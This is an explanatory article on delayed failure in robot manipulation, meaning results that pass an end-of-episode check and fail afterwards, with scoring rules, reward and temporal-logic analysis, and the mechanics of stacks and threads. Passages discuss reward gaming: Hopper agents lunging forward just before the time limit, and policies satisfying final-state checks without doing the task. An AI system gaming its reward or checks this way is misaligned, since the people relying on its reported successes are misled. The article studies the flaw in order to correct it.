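# Delayed failure in physical tasks: outcomes that pass the check at the end of an episode and fail later

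## What delayed failure is and how robot tasks are scored

In robotics, a delayed failure occurs when the physical result of a task passes a success check but does not last. For example, a robot stacks three blocks, a simulator or camera confirms that the third is on the second, and the tower topples two seconds later. A robot may also turn a bottle cap through the right angle and pass the check, but leave too little preload (the clamping force stored in a tightened cap, bolt or joint), so the cap works loose in transit. A press-fitted joint may be at the correct depth when measured, then slip when someone picks up the assembly. Each check was accurate when it ran, but it ran only once, too early to catch the failure.

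The problem comes up mainly in robot learning, where the result of an end-of-episode check is often used both to score the robot and to train it. A loose convention about when to check can therefore affect published scores and, potentially, how the robot behaves.

### Policies, episodes, rewards and checkers

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning-based robotics, describes a robot's work as a loop. Sensors measure the robot's body and surroundings, a model selects an action, a controller turns that action into motor commands, and the sensors measure the result. A robot's policy is the learned rule by which it chooses its actions. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the reset of the scene to the step at which recording and reward stop. A rollout is the recorded run of a policy through one episode, or past its end if someone lets the run continue.

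A success checker is the rule or model that takes the state of the scene and returns success or failure. In a simulator, the checker has exact positions, so it can be very short. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) gives the checker for Meta-World, a suite of simulated tabletop tasks, as $\|o - g\|_2 < \epsilon$, where $o$ is the position of the object, $g$ the goal position and $\epsilon$ a tolerance. Physical robot tasks don't come with exact positions, so a person watches, a model evaluates camera images, or a strip of tape marks how far a drawer has to close.

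The reward is a number that training is meant to increase. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions, receives reward and shifts towards the actions that led to more of it. In learning from demonstrations, the policy copies recorded examples and needs no reward, though a success checker usually still grades the result. A lenient checker used only for grading overstates how well a policy performs but does not train it to do anything worse.

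### Four ways to lose a result, and one that does not belong

The object may already be falling when the check runs. A block tipping off a tower passes through positions within tolerance, so a checker that tests only position can count it as a success. Meta-World's rule has no velocity term, so an object can satisfy it while sliding through the goal region. Adding a speed limit would remove most such cases, though probably not all, because a block hardly moves when it starts to topple.

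In other cases the object is at rest, but a small disturbance would upset it. For example, the third block in a tower may overhang so far that its center of mass is only just inside the edge of the block below. The tower could stand for a week if left undisturbed, so checking it again the next day would not reveal the problem. Revealing it takes a perturbation test, in which someone applies a deliberate push, pull, shake or change of parameters and checks whether the outcome survives. Whether such a tower counts as a bad result depends partly on the task, since a house of cards is not expected to survive a shaking table.

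Some results degrade slowly. The under-tightened cap, for example, does not move measurably during the episode, and a light tap may not shift it, but its grip weakens over hours or days. Delayed verification, which means checking the outcome after a wait, either again or for the first time, is the obvious way to detect this, provided the wait is long enough.

Finally, the robot may undo the result. The gripper opens, the checker returns success, and the withdrawing arm then knocks the block off. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe a similar case in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*. Three of them watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate, hold the cup above the table for a few seconds, put it down and tip it over. Two called the episode a failure and one called it a success. The ice stayed in the sink, so they disagreed about whether the cup was part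 of the task.

These cases differ in what engineers call the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a still-intact outcome fails, so no single waiting time suits all of them. The falling block has a very high hazard rate and fails within a fraction of a second. The overhanging block's rate is near zero but jumps whenever a door slams. The cap's rate is low but persistent. When the robot undoes its own work, nearly all of the hazard falls in the second or two while the arm is still close by.

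Delayed failure is different from a checker wrongly passing a task that the robot never completed. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing the cup, and point out that closure alone does not confirm a secure grasp. If a camera-based judge classifies the closed fingers as a grasp and returns success, nothing has failed later, because the robot never held the cup. One way to distinguish the two is to imagine a perfect instrument measuring the same success condition at the same instant. It would give the same result as the checker for the falling block, the overhanging block, the weak cap and the block that the arm is about to hit, but not for the empty gripper.

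Misreadings are common enough to swamp the subject if the two get mixed together. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, trained robots using only a video-reading model's estimates of progress as reward, and compared their own model in that role with general-purpose ones. They reviewed 100 rollouts by hand and sorted the failures by their main error. With GPT-5 supplying the reward, 42 percent of the failures came from the model perceiving a success that had not happened, for instance by taking an object hidden from view for one that the robot had lifted. With SOLE-R1 the figure was 9 percent. Better perception cures that kind of error. It does nothing for a tower that really is standing when the camera looks. (Audits of simulated checkers have turned up errors of both kinds.)

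### Three rules for when a success counts

A checker tests for success at a single instant, so a scoring rule must specify which instants count. The first-success rule counts an episode as a success if the checker returns success at any step, whatever happens afterwards. The end-of-episode rule uses only the result at the last step. A dwell window requires the success condition to hold without interruption for a set period before it counts. A condition that is met when checked but holds only briefly is called a transient success, and the three rules treat it differently.

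In an invented case, a robot is building the three-block tower, and the checker tests whether the third block rests on the second with the gripper open. At 6.0 seconds the robot releases the block and the condition becomes true. At 7.2 seconds the withdrawing gripper catches the block, which drops to the table. The robot retrieves it and at 9.0 seconds sets it back, this time off-centre. It stays up for 1.8 seconds, then topples at 10.8 seconds with nothing touching it. The verdict depends on the scoring rule and on when the episode ends.

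| Rule | Episode ends at 8 s | Episode ends at 10 s |
|---|---|---|
| First-success | Success, credited at 6.0 s | Success, credited at 6.0 s |
| End-of-episode | Failure | Success, credited at 10.0 s |
| Dwell window of 1 s | Success, credited at 7.0 s | Success, credited at 7.0 s |
| Dwell window of 2 s | Failure | Failure |

By 11 seconds there is no tower. The two-second window correctly fails the run in both columns, but it would have passed a placement that lasted 2.5 seconds. The verdict under the end-of-episode rule changes when the episode is two seconds longer, although the tower that earns the credit is no sturdier than the one before it. A dwell window is not always stricter than the end-of-episode rule. In the eight-second episode, the one-second window passes a run whose last frame shows the block on the table, because the window, as scored here, can end at any point in the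 episode. If a designer required the window to run up to the last step, the run would fail.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues suggest signal temporal logic as a notation for stating such requirements exactly. It has operators for conditions that must hold at all times or within a given interval, so it can easily express a dwell window. Software can evaluate its formulas on recorded data automatically.

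A first-success rule and an end-of-episode rule give the same verdict if the episode ends at the first success, because the last step is then the first successful one. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026), which tests general-purpose AI models on the ten household tasks of LIBERO-10, stops each episode as soon as the checker reports success. In the invented tower example, the recording would stop at 6.0 seconds, with the gripper still beside the block. Before each evaluation in that study, the simulator runs ten neutral steps with the gripper open so that the scene can settle, but there is no equivalent pause after the robot puts down a block, bowl or mug.

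### The rules in use

Researchers have not agreed on one scoring rule. The first-success rule seems to be the most common in simulated manipulation. The parallelized Meta-World study, like the original benchmark, counts success at any point, which it describes as less restrictive than requiring success at the end. *ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark for instruction following, also records success when the conditions are met during execution.

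The evaluation code in ManiSkill, an open simulation suite for manipulation, records both `success_once`, whether the task was successful at any point in the episode, and `success_at_end`, whether it was successful at the final step. The recommended set-up stops the environment from resetting on success, so that every episode runs to full length and `success_at_end` can be measured. Any episode that succeeds at the end has also succeeded once, so subtracting the second rate from the first gives the share of episodes in which the robot achieved the result and then lost it before time ran out. This share doesn't include failures after the final step or results that the robot lost and then restored.

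Few readers of papers will be able to do that subtraction. ManiSkill's guide to learning from demonstrations describes `success_once` as generally "the only metric that matters", and the only support it gives is that researchers using the suite typically report it. (The suite's guide to reinforcement learning lists the same two metrics without ranking them.) A better argument is that demonstrations usually stop once the job is done, so a policy trained on them has seen little of what to do next, and its mistakes afterwards may be poor evidence of whether it learned the task. That is a fair reason to report `success_once` but a weak one for leaving out the other number, particularly if anyone means to use the policy.

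Schroeder and colleagues state most explicitly that the success condition need not persist. Their evaluation accepts success at any timestep, so briefly lifting an object counts. They say they chose this rule for consistency with prior work on reinforcement learning for manipulation. In their case the lenient rule affects only the grade, since the policy never receives the ground-truth success signal during training.

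The rule is harmless in some of their real-robot tasks. One task is to touch a strawberry in a cluttered workspace, and the robot succeeds if the gripper touches it at any point. That is plainly right, because touching is an event and can't be undone later. Lifting a can off the table is arguably an event too. Closing a drawer is not, because a person wants the drawer to end up closed. Yet the criterion again accepts the drawer reaching its tape mark at any point, so a drawer that bounced open again would pass. For the task of pushing a can to a cube, the can has to end up within 1 cm of the cube. So even within one set of experiments, the written criteria tend to be based on the final state when the task is obviously about where something comes to rest.

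*OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) applies the first-success rule to a different kind of robot controller, an off-the-shelf coding agent that writes and runs its own control programs. The evaluator checks the benchmark's original success condition at every simulation step and keeps a recorded success even if the final state later changes. It does not tell the agent the result or stop the episode, which continues until the agent finishes, uses 500 turns or reaches 240 minutes of active time. The agent can therefore complete the task, fail to notice and undo the result by continuing, and the episode still counts as a success. The headline rates of 99.0 percent on CaP-Bench and 87.0 percent on LIBERO-PRO, two suites of simulated tasks, are first-success rates. They may well be close to the end-of-episode rates, but the scoring does not show whether they are.

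In the same set-up, the simulation advances only when a control command triggers a step, and it stays paused while the agent reasons or reads images. If the agent releases a block and then thinks for ten minutes, the block has no time to fall while the agent thinks. A second picture taken without a command in between shows the same scene.

Chu and colleagues give no reason for retaining a success. They report results under each benchmark's official success condition, which helps comparison with earlier systems, but they warn that the published figures they compare against come from different protocols. One rival system, for example, counts an episode as a failure if the agent runs out of time without declaring the task complete.

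Sung, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Industry*, chose the end-of-episode rule. Their benchmark has 216 simulated tasks in which a robot moves workpieces onto or off conveyors. Each task has a set of goals, the checker evaluates every goal at a boundary fixed before the run, and the episode succeeds only if all of them hold:

$$Y = \prod_{g \in \mathcal{G}} E(g)$$

Here $E(g)$ is 1 if goal $g$ holds at the boundary and 0 otherwise, so a single displaced part makes the product zero. The goals also require that the gripper has released the part, so the robot gets no credit for an object it is still holding in place.

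The conveyor's schedule determines when the episode ends. For a medium-difficulty unloading task at the slowest belt speed, the budget is 1.5 seconds before the first part arrives, three further arrival gaps of 5 seconds, 3 seconds for the robot's last cycle and a terminal buffer of 1.5 seconds. The total is 21 seconds, or 420 control steps at 20 per second. A part that the robot places early has to stay put for many seconds while the arm works around it, which is a decent test of whether the placement is stable. The last part might get only the 1.5-second buffer, or much less if the policy is running late, because the robot can use the buffer to finish its work. The evaluation protocol also mentions a fixed "settling dwell", the only thing resembling a dwell window in any of these rules.

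In tasks where the destination moves, a placed part must stay in its carrier when the carrier starts up again, so the task includes a built-in disturbance. However, once a part meets the alignment threshold, the simulator overwrites its position and velocity so that it travels with the slot. Sung and colleagues do this to suppress numerical chatter, but it also means that a marginally seated part has little chance to work loose as a real one might. The practical effect of the stricter timing rule is also still unknown, because none of the five policies they tested completed a full task in 360 rollouts each.

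Sung and colleagues say they fix the boundary and the goals in advance to make evaluation comparable, by which they mean that every policy should be tested under the same time limit and conditions. Schroeder and colleagues give a similar reason for the opposite rule, but they want new results to be comparable with old ones. Both aims are reasonable, but neither has much to do with whether the part stays where the robot put it.

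Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the designer of a behaviour write detailed success criteria before the trials and that someone else judge the trials, so that gaps in the wording show up. Their example criterion for the ice task requires the robot to pour all the ice into the sink and put the cup back on the table without tipping it over. This would have settled the argument among the three observers, but it doesn't specify how long the cup must remain standing.

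## Theory: why a reward at the episode boundary cannot tell lasting success from brief success

In reinforcement learning, training adjusts a policy to increase its expected return, which is the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less. If $R_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, the return is

$$G = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{k} R_k$$

The sum runs to infinity although episodes do not. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual way round this. The end of an episode counts as entry into an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and gives zero reward from then on. (They leave the first reward undiscounted, which divides every return by the same $\gamma$ and so changes no comparison.)

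Suppose that the episode ends as soon as the checker passes, at step $N$, that this step gives a reward of 1, and that no other step gives any. The return is $\gamma^N$ if the robot passes and zero if it never does, so the expected return of a policy $\pi$ is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N} \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{pass}\}\right]$$

Let $L$ be how long the result then lasts. $L$ does not appear in the formula, because every step after $N$ contributes zero. Two policies that pass equally often and take equally long therefore have the same return, even if one builds towers that stand for a year and the other's stand for a second. Adding a penalty for toppling would not help, because the tower topples after the episode has ended, when there is no step left at which to apply the penalty.

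### A hasty method and a careful one

The formula does contain $N$, so the boundary reward is not neutral between methods that take different lengths of time. Take two invented methods of stacking a block. Both pass the check 95 percent of the time, and the discount is 0.99 per step. The hasty method takes 50 steps, and half of its successful results last a minute. The careful method takes 100 steps, and 99 percent of its successful results last a minute. With a reward at the boundary, the expected returns are

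$$J_{\text{hasty}} = 0.95 \times 0.99^{50} \approx 0.57 \qquad J_{\text{careful}} = 0.95 \times 0.99^{100} \approx 0.35$$

The gap is wide. The hasty method could fail the check itself 42 percent of the time and still come out ahead.

Now suppose that the checker looks a minute later and gives the reward only if the block is still in place. Each return shrinks by the share of results that last:

$$J_{\text{hasty}} \approx 0.57 \times 0.50 \approx 0.29 \qquad J_{\text{careful}} \approx 0.35 \times 0.99 \approx 0.34$$

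The order reverses. These figures leave out the discount for the wait, which would shrink both methods' figures by the same factor and so cannot affect the order. At 20 control steps per second, the rate in LIBERO-Industry, a minute is 1,200 steps, and $0.99^{1200}$ is about six millionths. There would be almost no reward to learn from unless the designer stopped discounting during the wait or credited the later verdict to the step at which the robot finished.

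With the later check, reward still depends on speed as well as durability. If more than about 60 percent of the hasty method's results lasted a minute, it would again earn more reward than the careful method. Even at 50 percent, it would earn more if the discount factor were below about 0.986. At 0.99, the extra 50 steps reduce the careful method's reward by about 40 percent, which is a lot for two and a half seconds of robot time.

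A discount factor of 0.99 is realistic. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) uses it to test whether the internal representations of vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into robot actions, contain information about eventual success. It labels step $t$ of a successful recording of length $T$ with $0.99^{T-1-t}$, and every step of a failed recording with zero. This discount gives an effective horizon of about 100 steps, which suits tasks where most successful recordings finish in under 150 steps. In a successful recording, the label reaches its maximum of 1 at the last step, regardless of what would have happened to the object afterward.

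With no discount, the hasty and careful methods tie at 0.95, so the boundary reward favors neither lasting nor brief success.

### Letting the episode run on

One alternative is to run every episode to a fixed limit and give a reward of 1 at each step where the success condition holds. *Foresight Residual RL for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation with Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a reward of this kind for tasks that divide into phases, such as inserting a wrench and then turning a nut. It rewards only success in the final phase. That success can begin before the episode ends and last for several steps, so the return is a discounted sum. Each phase must also preserve what earlier phases achieved. The wrench has to stay inserted while the nut turns, so turning the nut tests the insertion. The final phase has no later phase to test it, only the steps that remain in the episode.

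If the robot places the block at step $N$ and it falls $L$ steps later, still within the limit, the return is

$$\sum_{k=N}^{N+L-1} \gamma^k = \frac{\gamma^{N} - \gamma^{N+L}}{1-\gamma}$$

so survival time now matters. Whether it matters enough depends on the discount and the limit. The table applies this reward to the hasty and careful methods with a limit of 200 steps, and supposes that results which last a minute also last to the limit.

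| When the short-lived results fall | Discount | Hasty | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps after placement | 0.99 | 28 | 22 |
| 20 steps after placement | None | 81 | 95 |
| After the limit | None | 143 | 96 |

A fall during the episode reduces the total reward, but finishing early increases it. With the discount, the hasty method still scores higher than the careful one, even though half its towers fall within a second. Removing the discount puts the careful method ahead. If the towers fall after the time limit, the total doesn't include the loss, and the hasty method gets 50 extra steps of reward for finishing sooner.

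A reward at every step also encourages the robot to hold the block in place until time runs out, unless the success condition requires an open gripper.

*MolmoSpaces* (2026), a set of simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, compares stopping episodes at success with running them to a fixed horizon of 300 steps. It finds that policies sometimes reach a successful state and then undo it before the episode ends. This is a reason to let episodes continue after success even when the results aren't used for training.

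### Treating a time limit as an interruption

Pardo and colleagues distinguish tasks with a real time limit from tasks in which the limit is only a convenience. In a race over a fixed period, nothing after the final second counts. In an indefinite task such as walking, the limit lets the robot restart from a new position and gather more varied experience. They say that treating this second kind of limit as a true ending is a common mistake.

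One of their toy problems, the Last Moment problem, has the structure of a delayed failure. An agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, and it receives a penalty of 1 on every later step. Under a fixed time limit, the best plan is to wait and jump on the last step, so that the episode ends before any penalties. An agent can learn this plan if it can see the remaining time. Otherwise, the best it can do is stay in A, provided the episode has more than one step.

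They found something similar in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. In 300-step episodes, an agent given the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before the limit. The extra distance raised its return, but the robot would have fallen if the simulation had continued. A stacking robot with a clock could have a similar incentive. With 60 steps left, the careful method from the earlier example cannot finish, so the hasty one is the better choice under the scoring rule.

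The remedy that Pardo and colleagues propose is to bootstrap at the time limit, which means adding an estimate of the reward that would have followed. If $r$ is the reward on the latest step, $s'$ the state it leads to and $\hat{v}(s')$ the estimated return from that state on, the learning target is

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at a true ending} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat{v}(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit} \end{cases}$$

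With this change, an agent trained on Hopper in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours.

Gymnasium, a widely used interface between simulated environments and learning code, now reports true endings as "terminated" and interruptions as "truncated". Its predecessor, Gym, gave a single "done" signal until version 0.26, and many programmers treated every ending the same way. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*, in July 2022 only one of the top four search results for tutorials on DQN, a standard learning algorithm, handled the distinction correctly.

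This correction does not help when an episode ends at first success. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives task success as its first example of termination, so code that correctly follows the guidance assigns a future value of zero to a finished tower, whether it is solid or about to fall. *From Reasoning to Action*, which tests models without training them, lists five normal ways for an episode to end, including limits of 900 control steps and 80 model calls and a cap on spending. Reaching the spending cap is an interruption, since it has nothing to do with the blocks. The checker reporting success would normally count as a true ending, even though the blocks can still fall afterward.

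A designer could treat success as an interruption too, and keep counting reward for each step on which the tower stands. Pardo and colleagues say that their method works for any early stop, as long as the environment itself has not ended the task. But $\hat{v}$ then has to distinguish towers that will stand from towers that will fall, and it can learn to do that only from episodes in which some towers fall. Hopping is repetitive, so $\hat{v}$ can learn what the states at the end of an episode are worth from similar states in the middle, but a finished tower may appear only in the last few steps. Pardo and colleagues recommend varied starting states when short episodes leave much unexplored, which here would mean starting some episodes with the tower already built. That might work for towers that fall within seconds, but it would hardly help with a cap that loosens overnight.

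### "Eventually", "always" and "eventually always"

Linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for conditions on a sequence of states, makes the scoring rules easier to compare. If $\varphi$ is a condition such as "the block is stacked", $F\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is eventually true, and $G\varphi$ means that it is true from now on. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) illustrates the operators with three standard control problems. Keeping a pole upright is $G\,\text{up}$, driving a car to a goal is $F\,\text{goal}$, and swinging a pendulum up and keeping it there is $FG\,\text{up}$, or "eventually always up".

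Stacking resembles the pendulum problem. $G\,\text{stacked}$ requires the blocks to be stacked at every step, which is too strict because they start on the table. $F\,\text{stacked}$ is the first-success rule, which only requires them to be stacked at some step. Every step after the first success is then "arbitrary", in the terminology of *Pointwise-in-Time Explanation for Linear Temporal Logic Rules* (2023).

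On an infinite sequence, $FG\,\text{stacked}$ means that after some moment the tower never falls, which is what a builder wants. De Giacomo and Vardi point out in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that the same formula is much weaker on a recording with a last step. On a recording with steps numbered from 0 to $n$, $F\psi$ holds at step $i$ if $\psi$ holds at some step from $i$ to $n$, and $G\psi$ holds at step $i$ if $\psi$ holds at every step from $i$ to $n$.

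- Suppose $FG\varphi$ holds at step 0. Then there is a step $j$ such that $\varphi$ holds at every step from $j$ to $n$. That range includes $n$, so $\varphi$ holds at the last step.
- Suppose instead that $\varphi$ holds at the last step, and choose $j = n$. The range from $n$ to $n$ contains only step $n$, so $G\varphi$ holds there, and therefore $FG\varphi$ holds at step 0.

"Eventually always" is therefore the same as the end-of-episode rule, which the invented tower passed in the ten-second episode, shortly before it toppled. De Giacomo and Vardi show that "always eventually", $GF\varphi$, also reduces to truth at the last step of a finite sequence. On an infinite sequence, it would instead allow the tower to keep falling, as long as the robot always rebuilt it.

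Extending the recording on paper supplies no evidence about what the blocks would do after it ends. Bauer and Haslum's *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited* describes a common approach in automated planning, which repeats the last state infinitely and evaluates the formula on the result. This is reasonable when nothing changes unless an agent acts, but a block that is already tipping keeps moving without any action. Under this approach, $FG\varphi$ still depends only on the last state. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali's *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* studies a different extension, in which an end marker repeats forever and every other proposition becomes false. Read literally on that extension, $FG\,\text{stacked}$ is false for every tower, including stable ones.

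### Reaching a result and holding it

Signal temporal logic adds time intervals to the operators. In the definitions that *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) gives, $F_{[a,b]}\varphi$ requires $\varphi$ at some time between $a$ and $b$ from now, and $G_{[a,b]}\varphi$ requires it throughout that interval. Together they express "reach it within $T$ and hold it for $\tau$":

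$$F_{[0,T]}\,G_{[0,\tau]}\,\varphi$$

This is a dwell window that must start by a deadline. The recording has to run until $T + \tau$ because a robot that finishes right at the deadline still needs its full window. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (2015) already used bounded requirements, with specifications of the forms $F_{[0,T]}\psi$ and $G_{[0,T]}\psi$.

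As with any dwell window, a tower can satisfy the formula and fall later. With $T$ at 10 seconds and $\tau$ at 1.5, the invented tower passes because the second placement stands from 9.0 to 10.8 seconds. A designer who wants the tower standing at a particular time can instead write $G_{[T,T+\tau]}\,\varphi$. The invented tower fails this test because it would have to stand from 10 to 11.5 seconds. PDDL 3.0, a language for planning problems, has similar constraints called "within", "hold-during" and "at end", which De Giacomo and colleagues translate into temporal logic.

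Yang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to prefer a bounded requirement. They prove that only formulas that can always be decided within a known, finite number of steps allow a learning algorithm to guarantee, with high probability, a nearly optimal policy after a finite number of interactions with an unknown environment. $F\varphi$, $G\varphi$ and $FG\varphi$ over infinite sequences do not meet this condition, but reach-and-hold does, because it is always decided by $T + \tau$.

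Their argument relies on events too rare to observe. If an event has probability $p$ per step, the chance of seeing it at least once in $N$ steps is at most $1-(1-p)^N$, and for any finite $N$, a small enough $p$ makes that chance negligible. Suppose a tower has a 1 in 100,000 chance of falling on each step. Someone who watches for 10,000 steps, about eight minutes at 20 steps per second, has about a 10 percent chance of seeing it fall. A learner that doesn't know how small $p$ might be can never conclude from watching alone that the tower is permanent.

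The theorem rules out a guarantee of learning durable results in an unconstrained environment, but they can still be learnable in practice. Yang and colleagues note that assumptions about the environment can restore the guarantee, and mechanics provides many such assumptions about blocks and bolts. Other methods keep the unbounded formula but train on an approximation with adjustable parameters. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) reviews several of these methods and describes them as proxies, since their optimal policies match the original objective only in a limit that no training run can reach.

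A reach-and-hold reward also requires memory. A tower that has stood for one second can look identical to one that has stood for three, yet only the older tower may have stood long enough to earn the reward. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) addresses the same problem in a task where an agent must return to a central region within 30 steps of visiting either of two targets. The agent must remember both that it visited a target and when. For a tower, a simple counter would be enough. It would increase by one for each step the block stays stacked, reset to zero if the block falls and trigger the reward at $\tau$. The counter should be part of the policy's observation, because otherwise identical observations will earn different rewards.

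The logic provides no guidance on how large $\tau$ should be, which depends on how soon stacks, caps and joints fail.

### Where the argument stops

A boundary reward favours fragile results only when they take less effort or time to produce. If a careful method takes $\Delta$ more steps than a hasty one, it still earns a higher expected return when its pass rate is more than $\gamma^{-\Delta}$ times as high, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. At a discount of 0.99, that factor is 1.65 for 50 extra steps, which is impossible to reach if the hasty method already passes 95 percent of the time. For five extra steps it is only 1.05, so a careful method that passes 95 percent of the time beats a hasty one that passes 90 percent. Such a difference in pass rates is quite plausible, because a sloppy placement is more likely both to fail the check and to fall later. Care can even save time if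 it avoids a second attempt.

Some training methods give speed less weight. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, describes SimpleVLA-RL, which trains a vision-language-action model using the simulator's success check as its only reward, one bit per episode. Without discounting, a faster way of doing the task has an advantage only when time is short. If two ways pass equally often, the reward favours neither, and the choice may depend on the demonstrations or on chance. Wan and colleagues also warn that a policy can learn to satisfy a final-state check without doing the task, but they note that researchers have so far demonstrated this in language models on reasoning tasks, not in robot policies. Experiments are needed to show how far trained robots drift towards fragile results.

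The argument also assumes a checker that tests only whether the success condition holds. The final state of the scene, $s_N$, often contains more information than that. Count $L$ as zero when the robot never passes. If $s_N$ includes everything that determines survival, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^N \cdot \mathbf{1}\{L \ge \tau\}\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^N \cdot P(L \ge \tau \mid s_N)\right]$$

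The left side is the expected return from waiting for $\tau$ and then checking, with no discount for the wait. The right side is the expected return when the reward at the boundary is the predicted chance of survival. The two sides are equal, so an accurate enough prediction can replace the wait.

Some failures are easy to predict. A block's velocity shows whether it is already tipping, contact forces can show that its weight is close to an edge, and a preload measurement identifies a loose cap. However, measuring the block alone cannot show whether the robot will knock it over while withdrawing, because that depends on what the policy does next. The checker's measurements also cannot predict a slammed door, although the checker may be able to estimate how hard a knock the tower could withstand.

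In principle, a single reading can even show that success will last indefinitely. The survey by Wan and colleagues describes certificates of forward invariance, which prove that a system starting inside a certain set of states never leaves it. Engineers use them to keep robots out of dangerous states, but the set could equally consist of states in which a tower is stable. The proof depends on an accurate model of the dynamics. When a neural network approximates the certificate, the guarantee also needs separate verification, which one of the surveyed methods omitted from its experiments.

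In signal temporal logic, robustness measures how far a signal is from violating the formula, which is different from physical sturdiness. In an example from Wan and colleagues, a gripper must close within 0.25 m of a table, and closing at 0.05 m scores higher than closing at 0.2 m because it is further inside the limit. If the signal is a block's position error, a high score indicates an accurate placement. It indicates resistance to toppling only if the signal is something like the distance from the center of mass to the supporting edge.

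Benchmarks may not use such signals even when the robot has relevant sensors. *Embodied Task Agents Can Perform Fine Manipulation through Tactile In-Context Learning* (2026) gives its agents touch data from both sides of the gripper, but judges can lifting by the can's pose. It keeps the benchmark's original definition of success and adds no separate criterion for whether the can hangs stably in the grip.

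## Mechanics: how soon stacks, caps and joints fail

How long a dwell window should last, or how long to wait before a later check, depends on what holds the object in place. Only balance holds a stack up, so a badly balanced one starts to fall at once. Clamping force and friction hold a cap or bolt on, and these can fade over days or give way the first time the object is shipped.

### Stacks

A stack stands if, at every level, the center of mass of everything above lies over the surface that supports it. Testing each pair of neighbors is not enough. Take three equal blocks of width $w$, each shifted $0.4w$ to the right of the block below. Either pair would be stable alone, because the upper block's center is less than $0.5w$ from the middle of the lower one. But measured from the middle of the bottom block, the upper two have their centers at $0.4w$ and $0.8w$, so their joint center is at

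$$\frac{0.4w + 0.8w}{2} = 0.6w$$

The bottom block ends at $0.5w$, so the stack falls. A checker that runs at the moment of release and tests only whether each block's center is over the block below would pass the stack.

The limit gets tighter as the stack grows. If each of $N$ equal blocks is shifted by $s$ from the one below, the combined center of mass of the blocks above the bottom one is $Ns/2$ from the bottom block's center, so $s$ must be less than $w/N$. Three blocks with shifts of $0.3w$ stand, but adding a fourth with the same shift makes the stack fall.

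If the blocks in the first stack are 5 cm cubes, the upper two turn about the edge of the bottom one and lean by 0.5 rad (about 29 degrees) within roughly a fifth of a second, or four control steps at 20 per second. An object has to start very close to balance to fall much later.

The simplest case is a thin upright rod of length $L$, standing on a lower end that does not slide. When it leans by a small angle $\theta$, gravity turns it with a torque of $mgL\theta/2$. Its moment of inertia about the lower end is $mL^2/3$, so

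$$\ddot{\theta} = k^2\theta, \qquad k = \sqrt{\frac{3g}{2L}}$$

If the rod starts at rest with a tilt of $\theta_0$, the solution is $\theta_0\cosh(kt)$, which soon becomes almost equal to $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta_0 e^{kt}$. The time to reach a final tilt $\theta_f$ is therefore

$$t = \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{2\theta_f}{\theta_0}$$

For a 15 cm rod, $k$ is about 9.9 per second. Falling to 0.5 rad takes about 0.7 seconds from a tilt of 0.001 rad, and starting a thousand times closer to vertical, at 0.000001 rad, only increases this to 1.4 seconds. Even if the top of the rod were off vertical by the width of one atom, it would fall in a little over two seconds. Length affects the fall time more than the starting tilt does, but the time grows only with the square root of length, so a rod ten times as long takes about three times as long to fall.

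Blocks have flat faces, so unlike the rod they have a range of stable positions. Just outside that range, they fall much as the rod does, with a lean that grows exponentially. A 5 cm cube with its center of mass one micrometer past the edge of its support leans by 0.5 rad in about two-thirds of a second. The invented tower that illustrated the scoring rules stood for 1.8 seconds and then toppled with nothing touching it. For rigid cubes of this size on a still table, a delay that long would require the center of mass to start less than an atom's width past the edge. In a real tower, a slower process, such as a gradual slide or a soft surface giving way, would have to bring the block to the edge first.

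A stable tower's geometry determines how strong a disturbance will topple it, so anyone who measures the positions of the blocks can calculate this. If the center of mass is a height $h$ above the supporting surface and a distance $a$ inside its edge, a steady sideways acceleration of about $ga/h$ starts to tip the tower. In the three-cube stack with shifts of $0.3w$, the upper two cubes have $a = 0.05w$ and $h = w$, so they start to tip when the table accelerates at only about $g/20$.

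A picture may therefore be enough to predict whether a tower will fall. In *Learning Manipulation under Physics Constraints with Visual Perception*, Li, Leonardis and colleagues (2019) generated towers with different numbers, sizes and arrangements of blocks. They rendered an image of each tower and labeled it by whether the tower fell in a physics engine. An image classifier trained on these labeled images then helped a real robot choose where to add a wooden block to an existing structure. The simulated wait was needed only to label the training data, so in use the robot needed just the image. A camera cannot resolve micrometers, but few placements are close enough to tipping for that to matter.

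### Caps and bolts left alone

Tightening a bolt stretches it slightly, and tightening a cap squeezes its liner (the soft disc that seals against the rim). The resulting preload pushes on the thread, which is a ramp wound around a cylinder. If $p$ is the pitch, the distance the part advances in one turn, and $d$ is the thread's diameter, the slope of the ramp is $p/\pi d$. The thread is self-locking, meaning that preload alone cannot unwind it, if the friction coefficient $\mu$ is larger than the slope:

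$$\mu > \frac{p}{\pi d}$$

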